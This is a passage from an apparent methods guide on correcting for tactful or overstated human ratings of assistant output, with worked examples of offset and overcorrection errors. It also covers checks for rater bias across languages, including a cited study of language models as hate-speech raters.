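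Later outcomes offer another check. The guide *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009) mentions comparing people's reports of voting with public records, and their reports of health with medical tests. For a speech, the developer could see whether the user read it out or rewrote it first. But outcomes depend on more than the user's opinion, since a user with no time to rewrite a speech may read it out even if she dislikes it.

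Averages can make a harmful correction look good. Suppose 20 of 100 raters overstate their opinions by three points on a ten-point scale and the other 80 say what they think. The average overstatement is 0.6 points, so the developer subtracts 0.6 from every rating.

| | Literal scores | After subtracting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | +0.6 | 0 |
| Average size of the error | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Error for a tactful rater | +3.0 | +2.4 |
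| Error for a plain-spoken rater | 0 | −0.6 |

The average error disappears, but the scores are now wrong for all 100 raters instead of 20. The developer should therefore check the size and direction of the errors separately for tactful and plain-spoken raters.

Overcorrection distorts blunt raters' scores the most. If the developer applied the tactful rater's formula, $2y - 5$, to the blunt rater, his 3 would become a 1 and his 2 would become −1, which is off the scale. To test for this, the developer can take raters whose public and private scores already match and count how many appear, after the correction, to dislike work they privately rated as decent.

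The developer should test the correction separately on people who are sincerely uncertain, asking them privately how good the speech is and how sure they are. If a user wrote "maybe the ending could be tighter", privately gave the speech a seven and wasn't sure about the ending, her corrected score should still be near seven. A corrected score of three would mean that her doubt had been treated as politeness. The developer should decide before the test how many such errors are acceptable, because the errors will be easy to excuse afterwards if the correction brings a large gain on tactful raters.

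Developers also need to break down results by language and rater group. Rasch models can do this with an extra term that measures whether a rater's severity changes with the kind of item, a check called differential rater functioning. If the check shows that a correction is accurate in English but two points too harsh in Japanese, the developer can switch it off for Japanese.

The same check applies to a language model that turns comments into scores, because it is a rater too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech and placed them on a scale built from human ratings. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and targeted group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level.

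The order of the questions also mattered. Reversing it nearly halved the odds that gpt-oss-120b, which labelled messages for WildReward, would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. On some questions the models agreed closely even though the answer categories for those questions did not work in the right order, so agreement between models can't replace testing them against people.

### Choosing how much to correct

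No published study appears to have compared literal scores, simple offsets and a tact-aware model against critics' private opinions of the same work. The choice among the three methods therefore depends on what the developer needs to know and how much data each rater has supplied.

Literal scores are usually enough when one person has judged all the answers being compared. Raj proved that a correction that always rises with the raw score never changes which answer a rater prefers, and 68.3% of preferences were predicted correctly with or without partial pooling. Openly negative remarks rarely need correcting either. Developers have little data for a personal correction when an anonymous chatbot user has given fewer than about five ratings, and most of these users seem to speak plainly anyway.

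An offset is worth adding when the developer has to pool different people's scores or decide whether a system is good enough to release. It corrects a steady habit of scoring high without adding a slope that could magnify noise, and it produced most of the gain in Raj's study. A separate slope or set of cut-points makes sense for raters who have judged 20 or more anchors and clearly compress the low end of the scale. If the anchors show no stable pattern in a rater's scoring, the developer can keep only the order of her scores, as *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes for raters with unknown and arbitrary scales.

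A full tact-aware model is worth the risk when kindness varies with the listener or with how bad the work is, and when false approval would do serious harm. Employees' comments on a tool that their manager chose might meet both conditions. The developer would need private ratings from some of the same employees, and the model would have to predict held-out ratings better than an offset does, without making blunt employees look hostile. Even then, two readings of a remark will sometimes be about equally likely under the model, and the assistant can ask the user what she would change first.
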